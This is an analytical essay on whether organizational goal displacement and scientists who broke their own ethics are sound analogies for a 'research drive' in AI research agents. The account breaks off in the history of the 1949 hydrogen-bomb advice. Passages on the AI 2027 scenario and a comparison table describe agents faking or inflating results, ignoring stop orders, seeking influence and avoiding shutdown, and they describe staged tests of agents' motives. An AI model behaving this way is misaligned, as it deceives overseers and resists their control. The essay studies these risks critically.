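# Goal displacement in organizations and driven scientists as analogies for AI agents trained to do research

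## What a research drive in an AI would be, and what an analogy can show

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research tasks over many steps, using tools such as code and web search. Developers train such agents partly by rewarding them for results. Some forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on the claim that this training could give an agent a research drive. An agent with this drive would pursue research progress for its own sake, regardless of why its developers wanted the research, and would treat their rules as obstacles.

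People who find the claim plausible often point to human precedents. One is goal displacement, in which people adopt something as a means to a goal and come to pursue it as an end, at the original goal's expense. For example, teachers adopt a test to find out what their pupils have learned, and some end up teaching to the test. The other is scientists who continue work they find compelling even though it violates ethical principles they have stated. Whether we can learn anything about a machine from either precedent depends on how the machine comes to act as it does.

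### From language model to research agent

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs the network over an enormous body of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word, and the program adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more probable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes a network early in this stage as having reflexes more than goals. For example, it follows "Pleased to meet" with "you". By the end of pretraining, the network can continue a physics paper or a computer program appropriately, because this ability improves its predictions.

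Developers then train the model to answer instructions, and after that they turn to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, for example making a program run faster. A grader, which may be a set of automatic tests, a person or another model, turns the attempt into a number, the reward. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. In the simplest version the change in the weights after one attempt is

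Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log p(attempt)

Here θ is the model's weights, p(attempt) is the probability that the model produces this attempt, R is the attempt's reward, b is the average reward of comparable attempts, and α is the step size. The last term, ∇ log p, is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more probable. The algorithm moves the weights in that direction if the attempt's reward was above average, and in the opposite direction if it was below.

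The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, so the formula does not itself give the model a desire for reward or for anything else. The update strengthens whatever processing led to the good attempt, whether that processing was directed at the task, the score, or something that happened to go along with both.

In addition, the grader can rarely measure what the developers want, which is findings that are true and useful. It can score a benchmark figure, a passed test or a judge's opinion, but each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. *AI 2027* gives an example. Its fictional company gives a thousand copies of a model some processors, an internet connection and a set of research challenges, with the rule "The more impressive it is, the higher your score." An impressive result can be false. In the scenario, a model called Agent-3 sometimes uses the statistical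 tricks of human scientists to make dull experiments look exciting, and before its honesty training it occasionally fabricates data.

A terminal goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because doing so serves another goal. For example, one model might tell the truth because honesty is one of its terminal goals, while another might treat honesty as an instrumental goal because truthful answers have earned good ratings. Both would give the same answers until a lie would earn a better rating and nobody could catch it.

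Saying that a model wants an outcome means that its actions tend to bring that outcome about across many situations, by whatever route is available. This implies nothing about whether the model has feelings. The description may also be too simple. The fictional safety researchers in *AI 2027* suspect that the idea of an AI's true goals is a massive oversimplification, but they keep using it because they have no better theory.

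### Three things that people call a research drive

Writers use "research drive", and looser words such as "motivated" or "obsessed", for at least three dispositions.

- **Task persistence** is a tendency to finish the task that someone has assigned. It is a large part of what makes an agent useful, and developers train for it on purpose.
- **Score-seeking** is a tendency to do whatever brings a high score. Research is then a means, and a dispensable one.
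- **A research drive** in the strict sense is a tendency to pursue research progress as an end, even where the agent's instructions or its developers' purposes no longer call for it.

While a project runs normally, an outsider would struggle to tell them apart, since good research completes the task, earns the score and also makes progress. The difference shows when a project is cancelled. Suppose a company sets an agent to find a way to halve the memory that a language model needs, and plans to judge the method on a benchmark. The work should take ten days. On the fifth day, the company licenses a competitor's method, and a manager tells the agent to stop all jobs, release the processors and leave a one-page note. An agent that works as intended does so, even if its unfinished experiments look promising.

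| Disposition | After the order to stop | If a faked benchmark result would pass | If a more promising question had turned up on day three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task persistence | Runs the remaining experiments anyway, or presses for five more days; stops once the method works | Gains little from it, because the method would still not work | Leaves it alone |
| Score-seeking | Stops at once if the grader rewards obedience; carries on if the benchmark still counts | Fakes the result | Takes it up only if it is worth more points |
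| Research drive | Looks for other ways to continue: spare processors, a related experiment inside the next assignment, a note written to get the project revived | Has no use for a false finding, though it might exaggerate its progress to keep the project alive | Drops the assigned task for the new question |

People tend to overlook the last column. An agent with a strict research drive can be a worse employee than a merely persistent one even before anyone cancels its work, because it is driven to pursue the most promising question rather than the one it was assigned.

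The remedies differ too. Making a grader harder to fool removes much of what a score-seeking agent could gain by cheating. It does far less against a research drive, because an agent that cares about real progress would do well under an accurate grader, and training would keep strengthening whatever made it care. The obvious remedy for task persistence is to include cancelled projects in training and reward the agent for stopping.

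Investigators could learn little about an agent's motives from one cancelled project. An agent that carries on may have misread the message, and one that stops may do so because its monitors reward stopping. Investigators would have to change who is watching and what earns points, and see which behaviour persists. In *AI 2027*, the company's safety team has tests of this kind for Agent-3. The team can lead the model to believe that the employee who monitors it is away on sick leave, or have it judge the same plan twice, first as the company's own work and then as a competitor's. But Agent-3 is clever enough to guess that some situations are staged. The evidence remains inconclusive, and the researchers still disagree about whether their AIs are trying to follow instructions, seeking reinforcement or doing something else.

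*AI 2027* is more definite about the successor, Agent-4, which surpasses every human at AI research. It warns about anthropomorphism, but describes Agent-4 as liking to succeed at tasks and to drive AI capabilities forward, and as treating everything else as an annoying constraint, like a chief executive who wants a profit and "complies with regulations only insofar as he must". In the scenario, the collective of Agent-4's copies wants, roughly, to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown.

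That is a research drive in the strict sense, mixed with task persistence and a desire for influence. However, the scenario stipulates these motives because it needed some concrete set. It labels its account of Agent-4's psychology as speculation and says the literature has no consensus on what goals such systems would have. Agent-4 therefore illustrates what the claim means but isn't evidence that it is true.

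### How much research AI agents now do

Part of the scenario's premise already holds, because AI agents do a good deal of research work inside the companies that build them. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September 6 post, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its humans worked.

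Running time measures effort, though, and the same post gives reasons to be cautious about what that effort achieves. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, from November 18, 2026, still describes the agents' performance as uneven.

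Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, measures this differently. It grades its research and development work on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 4, labeled "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, and none at level 5. Mint puts the level 4 share at less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March. Anthropic built the index by examining internal records, including Slack messages.

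CORE-Bench is a test that outsiders can follow, in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and fifteen months later had little of the test left to solve. Reproducing a paper is a prerequisite for original research but still some way short of it.

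METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which makes the review harder for others to verify.

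These numbers don't show whether the agents have a research drive, but they do indicate how much room one would have to affect their behavior. As long as people pick the problems, a drive could appear only in how an agent handles the problem it is given, for instance if it widens the task without saying so or continues after being told to stop. An agent at the "leads" level has more opportunities to do such things because it chooses most of the steps between the prompt and the result, and its supervisor may look at only some of those steps.

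### What an argument from analogy needs

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. Toxicologists reason this way when they expect a compound that damages rat livers to damage human livers. The inference depends on both species sharing a mechanism, in which the liver breaks the compound down into the same poisonous product. Unrelated similarities, such as having two eyes, don't strengthen it. If the human liver turns out to lack the enzyme that makes the poison, the inference fails, however alike the two species are in other respects.

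The first requirement for an analogy is that its source case happened as people tell it. This can be hard to meet when the case is a story about motives. A physicist who kept working on a weapon because he feared an enemy would build it first, or because he would not desert his colleagues, is not a precedent for a research drive, even if he also enjoyed the work.

The target of the analogy needs an equally exact description, one that specifies which of the three dispositions is meant. An official who pursues a performance figure and neglects the public resembles a score-seeking agent. A scientist who cannot leave a problem alone resembles an agent with a research drive in the strict sense. Citing both as evidence for "misaligned goals" combines two separate arguments, and a strong case for one gives the other very little support.

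The analogy also needs a shared mechanism, which is the hardest part to establish. Managers promote people whose numbers look good, and a training algorithm strengthens behaviour that scored well, so pressure from a measure is at least a candidate for a common cause in organizations and trained models. A common cause is harder to identify for scientists and models. Human curiosity has a biological history that no language model shares, so the analogy needs some reason to think that training can produce a disposition that affects behaviour in the same way.

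The last requirement is that the two cases do not differ in a decisive way, and which differences are decisive depends on the mechanism. Models, unlike officials, have no careers to protect. That difference defeats the analogy if officials cling to procedure mainly out of fear for their careers, but it hardly matters if they do so because their superiors have rewarded it for years. A list of ways in which AIs are unlike people therefore does not show that the analogy fails until someone has identified what caused the behavior in people.

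Even an analogy that meets all four requirements can show only that an outcome is possible for a certain kind of system, and suggest the conditions under which to look for it. It cannot show how often the outcome occurs, because people tend to remember the cases with dramatic results. We cannot learn from a handful of these how many officials kept sight of their purpose or how many scientists set their work aside.

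J. Robert Oppenheimer used "technically sweet" to describe a problem so attractive that people solve it first and debate its use afterwards. Writers on AI usually apply the phrase to the people who build it. The forecast of a research drive applies it to the AI itself. That claim needs separate evidence, because developers could be captivated by their problem and still train a model that stops when they tell it to.

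## Goal displacement in organizations: what it is and when it happens

People set up organizations for a purpose, such as finding work for the unemployed, and then add rules, offices and statistics to serve that purpose. Goal displacement happens when one of these becomes an end in itself and the original purpose suffers. Both conditions must hold, so a clerk who loves tidy files but serves the public well does not qualify, and neither does an agency that fails because it has run out of money.

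### Merton's account of the rule-bound official

The standard account comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", reprinted with slight changes in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). The essay starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's description of bureaucracy, in which trained and salaried officials apply general rules to individual cases. Weber focused on what this arrangement achieves, chiefly precision, reliability and efficiency, while Merton asked where it fails.

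His argument has four steps:

1. A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules.
2. Devoted officials come to treat the rules as absolute and stop thinking of them as serving a purpose.
3. These officials adapt badly to special cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The features that make the bureaucracy efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases.

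The second step needs explaining, since an official could follow a rule every day and still remember what it is for. Merton attributes it to a safety margin. Just as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load, a bureaucracy instils stronger feelings about duty than the work strictly requires. These feelings then shift from the organization's aims to the details of behaviour that the rules prescribe, so that, in the phrase Merton quotes, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

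His main example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. He then went to Antarctica with the expedition, travelling on a ship under the American flag and living at Little America, a base in territory that Americans had explored and occupied. The naturalization bureau replied that it could not assume Little America was American soil, because that would mean taking a position on an international question, so it held that Balchen had broken his residence.

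The case fits the third step well, because nobody who wrote the residence rule was thinking of polar expeditions. It is poor evidence for the second step, because the officials may have privately thought the outcome absurd and still reasonably concluded that a naturalization office should not settle territorial claims.

Merton also borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", in which a skill that worked in the past produces the wrong response once conditions change. The critic Kenneth Burke had illustrated it with chickens that learn to come for food when a bell rings, and later come to the same bell and are slaughtered. Trained incapacity can look identical to goal displacement from outside, but it is a different failure, because the chickens still want food and are mistaken about what the bell means, whereas Merton's official has stopped caring what the rule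 is for.

Merton partly blamed the career that a bureaucracy offers. Officials are promoted by seniority, get raises in fixed steps, and retire on a pension. An official can expect all of this by following the rules, and takes a risk for no gain by bending them for a deserving applicant. Merton thought that these incentives go too far and make officials timid. Because promotion goes by seniority, colleagues also hardly compete, so they tend to stick together. If an elected superior slights them, they may withhold information and let him make mistakes, or bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read.

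Merton argued that officials take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on it. He called ordinary self-interest a "much too facile and partly erroneous" explanation. He compared officials with pickpockets, who delight in mastering how to steal from a left front trouser pocket despite the risk.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the French sociologist Michel Crozier questioned Merton's whole scheme, which he read as implying a vicious circle. Rigid officials handle cases badly and quarrel with the public, managers respond with more regulation, and the regulation makes the officials more rigid. By that logic, a bureaucracy should get steadily worse. Crozier asked why it does not, and why people would keep a system that fails to bring the results they want.

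Crozier thought that officials act on strategy as well as feeling. He drew on the work of Alvin Gouldner, an American sociologist who had found that supervisors and workers both use rules as bargaining tools, since either side can insist on a rule or agree to overlook it. An official who cites the rulebook may therefore be protecting his position without being attached to the rule. Merton's examples are not enough to determine whether his reading or Crozier's is right, because they don't show how the officials would have acted under different incentives.

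### How a means can outlive its purpose

Merton cited the psychologist Gordon Allport for the psychology behind the second step. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) rejected the view that every adult motive is a version of some inborn one, such as hunger or sex. He proposed that adult motives grow out of earlier motives and then operate independently of them, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker and no longer needs the wages. Another is the craftsman who cannot do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money and nobody praises it.

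Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often kept performing it after they had eaten their fill. In another study, an experimenter applied collodion, a sticky film, to rats' ears twice, four days apart, which made the rats scratch and clean themselves. A month after the study began, no irritation was visible under a microscope, yet the rats still made far more cleaning movements than untreated rats. Industrial researchers had found that workers who sped up for a bonus kept the faster pace after the bonus ended.

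These findings show that behaviour can continue without its original reward, but not that the animal or worker wants the behaviour for its own sake. A habit also continues for a while, and Allport acknowledged that the scratching study does not establish whether the habit was permanent. A motive should also lead someone to overcome obstacles and find new routes to the same end. Allport relied mainly on everyday examples and biographies, such as Louis Pasteur's, to show this.

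The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practised activities turn into motives, he argued, people should be most driven to do what they have practised most, yet they walk and dress in order to do other things. Allport conceded the point and narrowed his claim: a skill has driving force while it is still imperfect, and loses it once it becomes automatic. Someone learning to drive, for example, is eager to drive, but with practice comes to drive only to get somewhere. Some pursuits, however, can never be complete, and Allport named art, science, religion and love.

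The correction is a problem for Merton's account. A clerk masters stamping forms by the book within months, so on Allport's amended theory it should stop being a motive. Something else would then have to keep the clerk following the rules, perhaps pride in his standing or fear for his pension. Science does meet Allport's condition, because each answer raises further questions. His theory therefore fits a researcher who cannot stop better than it fits a bureaucrat, although writers usually cite it to explain the bureaucrat.

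### Survival, allies and measures as ends

An organization's survival, like its rules, can start as a means and take the place of the goal. The German-born sociologist Robert Michels described this in *Political Parties* (1911), which was largely about the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. The party aimed for socialism and for democracy within its own ranks. To achieve either against a hostile state, it needed an organization with newspapers, funds and full-time officials. These officials soon knew more than the members about procedure and finance, and they controlled the party press. Most members were content to leave the work to them. The officials also depended on the party for their incomes, and many could not easily have returned to manual work.

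Michels argued that such a party becomes cautious. The government had banned its organizations between 1878 and 1890, and any bold action might bring the police back and destroy what members had built over decades. Leaders therefore avoided the confrontations they had, in theory, built the party for. Crozier describes the resulting dilemma as one in which democratic action is possible only through bureaucratic organization, which destroys democratic values.

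Michels called the tendency towards rule by a few an "iron law", but a study centred on one party cannot support so strong a claim. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two organized parties regularly competed for office and replaced each other. Michels's account also mixes displacement with self-interest. A leader might avoid a general strike to save the party, which is displacement, or to save his salary, which is self-interest, and Michels thought that both motives were at work.

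Philip Selznick studied how the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) changed its aims to keep powerful outsiders on its side. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to develop a poor river valley through dams, cheap electricity, fertilizer and conservation. Local institutions might have opposed a federal agency, so the TVA ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their county agents. Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) called this co-optation, which means bringing potential opponents into an organization's decision-making to remove a threat.

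The arrangement won the agency support, but the colleges had close ties to better-off farmers and to the Farm Bureau, which lobbied for them. The TVA's agricultural staff came to defend these allies' interests. They opposed other federal programmes that helped poorer farmers, and they pressed the agency to buy as little land as possible around its reservoirs, although it had earlier planned to hold a wide strip for public use and conservation. Each concession was reasonable in exchange for support, and over the years the concessions changed what the agency did. This could happen even if few of the people involved valued the alliance for its own sake.

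Peter Blau's study of a state employment agency, in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), shows a measure replacing a goal. The agency's interviewers tried to match job seekers with openings that employers had reported. At first, management counted how many interviews each interviewer held. A short interview counted as much as a long one, so interviewers got no credit for spending an hour telephoning employers on behalf of a difficult client. According to the Management And Accounting Web's summary of a 1956 paper by V. F. Ridgway on performance measures, interviewers hurried and placed very few applicants.

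A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a careful interview takes an hour and leads to a job half the time, while a hurried one takes fifteen minutes and leads to a job one time in twelve. In a forty-hour week, a careful interviewer holds 40 interviews and places 20 people, while a hurried one holds 160 and places about 13. If they are scored on the number of interviews, the hurried interviewer scores four times as high despite placing a third fewer people.

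Management then introduced a fuller set of statistics, which covered interviews, referrals to employers and placements, along with ratios such as the share of interviews that ended in a placement. This helped by giving interviewers a reason to find people jobs. But only one interviewer could get credit for filling each opening, so some began to hide the slips describing new openings from their colleagues. Some also claimed placements for workers whose former employer was about to take them back anyway.

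bioinfoxy's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2008), a blog summary of a book by Robert Austin, describes what seems to be the same agency and explains why it did not measure what it really wanted. A placement was a success if the person still had the job six months later. But employers whose vacancies were full had no interest in answering questions about this, so management used placements as the proxy. According to bioinfoxy, interviewers placed unqualified candidates and destroyed the records of interviews that had come to nothing. A blog's summary of a book that itself retells the case is weak support for those details. The motive for destroying records is easy to see, however: an interviewer with 20 placements from 100 interviews has a success rate of 20%, which becomes 40% if 50 records disappear.

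Blau compared two sections of the agency. In one, the supervisor relied heavily on the statistics, and interviewers competed and hoarded job openings. In the other, interviewers shared openings and looked down on colleagues who did not. Within the competitive section, interviewers who hoarded did better individually, but the cooperative section filled a larger share of its openings. Blau attributed the difference in behavior to the cooperative section's greater job security when the group formed, its members' shared idea of professional conduct, and a supervisor who gave the figures less weight. The agency used the same statistics for both sections, so the existence of a measure cannot by itself explain the hoarding.

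### Goodhart's law, self-interest and goal succession

*Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (Austin, 1996) uses the term "dysfunction" for what happened at the employment agency. In the foreword, Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister define dysfunction as a case in which the measured parameter goes up while the goal gets worse. They consider it the usual result of measurement. Many people would call it Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

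Goodhart's law concerns the relationship between a measure and a goal, whereas goal displacement concerns what people pursue. Goodhart's law can hold without goal displacement. For example, after a central bank starts to control the money supply, it may find that the money supply no longer predicts inflation. It can then drop the indicator and still want low inflation as much as before. Goal displacement can also occur without Goodhart's law, since Merton's official can cling to a residence rule even when he has no statistics to improve.

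A version of Goodhart's law needs no change in anybody's behaviour. Suppose that a test score is the sum of ability and luck, that the two are independent, and that both follow a bell curve. Then

expected ability above average = [Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(luck))] · (score above average)

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If ability and luck vary equally, the fraction is one half, and people who score 20 points above average have only 10 points more ability than average. A school that admits the top scorers will be disappointed even if no applicant crammed or cheated. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), count this as one of four variants.

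Self-interest is harder to separate from displacement, because both can produce the same conduct for years. An interviewer who hides job slips to keep a good rating wants to keep his job, and his placement figure is only a means to that. The agency's effort has moved from its purpose to a number, but perhaps nobody there values the number for itself. As with a research agent, the test is to stop rewarding the figure. An interviewer who wanted only the good rating would lose interest in the figure, while one who had come to value it for itself would keep pursuing it.

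Displacement can also occur without selfish motives. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) examines how measurement in public services produces dysfunctional results "even when people operate with the best of intentions". One cause is misunderstanding. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway argued that staff tend to read even a purely informational measure as defining what matters in their job. A conscientious employee who believes this will neglect unmeasured parts of the work while trying to do well.

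An organization can also change its goal openly, which David Sills called goal succession. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio. In 1955 the Salk vaccine, which the foundation had helped fund, proved effective. The charity was about to lose its main purpose, but it had a national network of volunteers and a proven way of raising money. In 1958 its leaders announced a new programme that included birth defects, on which the organization still works.

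The foundation changed its goal without harming polio patients. It had largely achieved its first goal, its leaders announced the new one, and donors could decide whether to support it. A sceptic could still describe this as Michels's pattern, since the organization found a reason to keep existing. But it would have been displacement if the leaders had instead slowed the vaccine to protect their fundraising.

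### Ritualism and its opposite

Two years before his essay on bureaucracy, Merton (1938) described the rule-bound official as one extreme of a wider scheme. *Social Structure and Anomie* distinguishes the goals that a culture holds up from the means that its institutions permit. A group can overemphasize either. At one extreme, which Merton called ritualism, members forget the original purposes and keep to the prescribed conduct almost obsessively. At the other, the goal matters so much that people will use any means that works, and only technical considerations limit their choice.

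Merton's examples of this second extreme include a football player who secretly punches the opposing star and a poker player who deals himself four aces. In his account, such people know the rules but no longer feel committed to them, because winning has become all that matters. The most extreme case is someone who cheats at solitaire, where there is no opponent and nothing to win.

For individuals, Merton set out five possible responses.

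| Response | Attitude to the culture's goal | Attitude to the permitted means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts |
| Innovation | Accepts | Rejects |
| Ritualism | Gives up | Accepts |
| Retreatism | Gives up | Rejects |
| Rebellion | Replaces with a new goal | Replaces with new means |

"Innovation" here covers fraud and theft as well as invention, and one of Merton's examples is Al Capone. Merton thought that conformity was by far the most common response in any society, since a society could not last otherwise. Upbringing partly determines which of the other responses people adopt. They tend towards innovation if they have absorbed the goal more than the rules, and towards ritualism if they have absorbed the rules to an extreme degree.

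An AI that pursues research and treats human rules as obstacles is an innovator in Merton's sense. The red tape of the naturalization bureau is an example of the opposite failing, and taken alone it would suggest an agent that follows its procedures too faithfully. For goal displacement to produce an AI that treats rules as obstacles, two things would have to happen. Research, which the developers wanted as a means to something else, would have to become an end for the agent. The agent would then have to value that end so much that it was willing to use any effective means. Studies of rule-bound officials bear only on the first stage. The second has closer parallels in organizations whose managers demand that staff meet a numerical target and do not ask how they met it.

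### What studies of targets have found

In *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals* (1968), W. Keith Warner and A. Eugene Havens proposed that intangible goals lead to displacement. Many organizations have aims such as better citizenship or spiritual growth, which are too vague to guide staff's daily work or to show whether that work has succeeded. Members therefore turn to attendance, membership and budgets, which are much easier to see, and to maintaining the organization itself, while the stated aims remain in its documents. The paper's argument is mainly conceptual, so this is a hypothesis, and the paper does not measure how often intangible goals are displaced.

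People who tried to measure public services had met the same difficulty much earlier. *Holding Accountability to Account* describes *Measuring Municipal Activities* (1938), by Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon. The book reviewed ways to evaluate police, fire, library and other city services, and concluded that numerical measures were mostly inappropriate. Most of these services have several purposes, and no formula determines how much each should count. It was also impossible to tell how much of a city's better results came from greater effort or skill and how much came from easier conditions.

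John Bohte and Kenneth Meier studied Texas schools in *Goal Displacement* (2000). Texas rated its schools partly on the share of pupils who passed a state test. Schools could exempt some pupils, such as some in special education or with limited English, and an exempt pupil could not lower the pass rate. If 70 of 100 pupils would pass, exempting 12 who would fail raises the rate from 70% to almost 80% without any pupil learning more. Bohte and Meier treated high exemption rates as a sign of organizational cheating. They compared school districts statistically and found that those with harder educational tasks and scarcer resources tended to have higher exemption rates.

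Exemptions are an imperfect indicator of cheating because many were proper. A district with many recent immigrants, for example, will have more pupils who cannot take a test in English, and statistical controls only partly account for such differences. The finding fits the idea that staff under strain look for easier ways to reach a target, but it does not show how much of the exempting was cheating.

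Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt had more direct evidence in *Rotten Apples* (2003), which used test results from Chicago's elementary schools. They looked for classrooms that had both a sudden jump in scores that vanished the next year and suspicious answer patterns, such as identical strings of answers from several pupils. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, and more often when the incentives to cheat increased. Their method would miss careful cheats, and it did not measure milder distortions such as drilling for the test. Even so, the estimate suggests that most teachers under this pressure did not falsify answers.

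Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined a much harsher regime in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). From 2001, the British government gave each hospital organization in England a rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few targets for waiting times. Six of the chief executives of the first twelve zero-rated hospitals lost their jobs. Bevan and Hood found large reported improvements. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004.

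They also found several kinds of gaming, by which they meant reaching a target on paper or at the expense of unmeasured care:

- Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of them had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.
- Ambulance services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening. The share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls in some services to over 50% in others, far more than differences in illness could plausibly explain.
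- An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, for which there was no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their vision.

For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients said so in an independent survey. The gap is too large to ignore, but it can't be treated as a measure of falsification, because patients may misjudge how long they waited or start the clock at a different moment from the hospital. Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was because nobody audited the figures systematically. They saw the lack of audits as part of the problem, because the government had built a system that rewarded gaming and then made little effort to detect it.

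Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested the emergency-room target more directly in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009). Critics had warned that hospitals might take staff and attention away from unmeasured work, hurry patients out and make their care worse, or make the figures look better without treating anybody faster. Kelman and Friedman turned such predictions into statistical tests and applied them to data from English hospitals. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the two researchers found no evidence of any of the distortions they looked for.

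This null result covers only harm that the available data would reveal, and the national pattern could hide a few dishonest hospitals. The study is still the most direct test here of whether a target damaged the service it was supposed to improve, and its result is evidence against the view that measurement always causes such damage. Most of Bevan and Hood's clearest cases also concern other targets, for ambulances and outpatient appointments, so the two studies conflict less than they first seem to.

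The emergency-room target differed from the others in ways that could explain the result. Patients want shorter waits, so the measure was close to at least part of the goal. Hospitals could meet it by working better, for example by ordering tests sooner and freeing beds earlier in the day. The final target was 98% rather than 100%, which left room for patients who needed to stay longer. By contrast, an ambulance service far from its patients could not easily reduce that distance, but it could reclassify a call in seconds. This explanation is an inference from the two studies, neither of which isolated these features experimentally.

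### The conditions the evidence supports

A measure appears to displace the real goal only when several conditions hold at once. The real goal is hard to observe, as lasting employment was for Blau's agency, while a stand-in is easy to count. Someone's job or reputation depends on the count. Staff can raise the count with less effort than doing the work would take, and they can expect nobody to check. The Texas results suggest that scarce resources make this shortcut more attractive, although that evidence is correlational. Shared professional standards and a supervisor who looks beyond the figures may protect against displacement, since they held back hoarding in Blau's cooperative section under the same statistics.

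The form of displacement Merton described requires different conditions, namely long training in a fixed set of rules and a career that rewards following them. It becomes visible when a case arises that the rules were not designed for. His officials had secure jobs, while the English hospital managers feared losing theirs, so displacement does not require job insecurity. But Merton supported his account with illustrations and did not compare agencies that promote by seniority with agencies that promote on other grounds.

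The evidence is weakest on whether individuals come to value a means as an end. Bevan and Hood, Bohte and Meier, and Jacob and Levitt all studied staff while the target was in force, when someone who valued the number for itself would have acted the same way as someone who feared the consequences of missing it. Allport's bonus workers are stronger evidence because they kept up their pace after the extra pay stopped, but they may simply have grown used to that pace.

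## Scientists who worked against ethics they had stated

The human precedent closest to a research drive is a scientist who objects to a piece of work on ethical grounds and later does it because the work is compelling. A case passes the test here only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Objection.** The scientist voiced an ethical objection to the work, or accepted a code that forbids it, before doing it.
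2. **Participation.** The scientist then did the work.
3. **Attraction.** Documents show that the appeal of the work was part of the reason.

If a scientist did not object to the work beforehand, the case shows only enthusiasm. The appeal of the work need not be the scientist's only reason for doing it, since few people act from a single motive.

Explanations given long afterwards deserve less weight. Michael Nielsen's *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023) observes that people now justify the wartime atomic bomb project by the lives it saved or the nuclear deterrence that followed. He writes that these reasons played little or no role for most participants at first.

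### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Those bombs release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to reach the temperature fusion requires. Physicists had discussed such a weapon, which they called the Super, since 1942.

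The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then asked its General Advisory Committee whether to respond with an all-out effort to build the Super. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should refrain from it.

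The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even if people worked on it imaginatively and together, but none of the eight members present would endorse the effort. In the same report, they asked the Atomic Energy Commission to study ways of producing more fissionable material and to intensify work on atomic weapons for tactical use, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

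They objected mainly to the scale of the destruction. The radius of a bomb's blast grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area it destroys follows

area ∝ energy^(2/3)

A bomb with 100 times the energy destroys about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times as much. The committee estimated 20 to 100 times the area, or hundreds of square miles. Few targets other than large cities are that big, and the members concluded that using the bomb would mean deciding to slaughter civilians.

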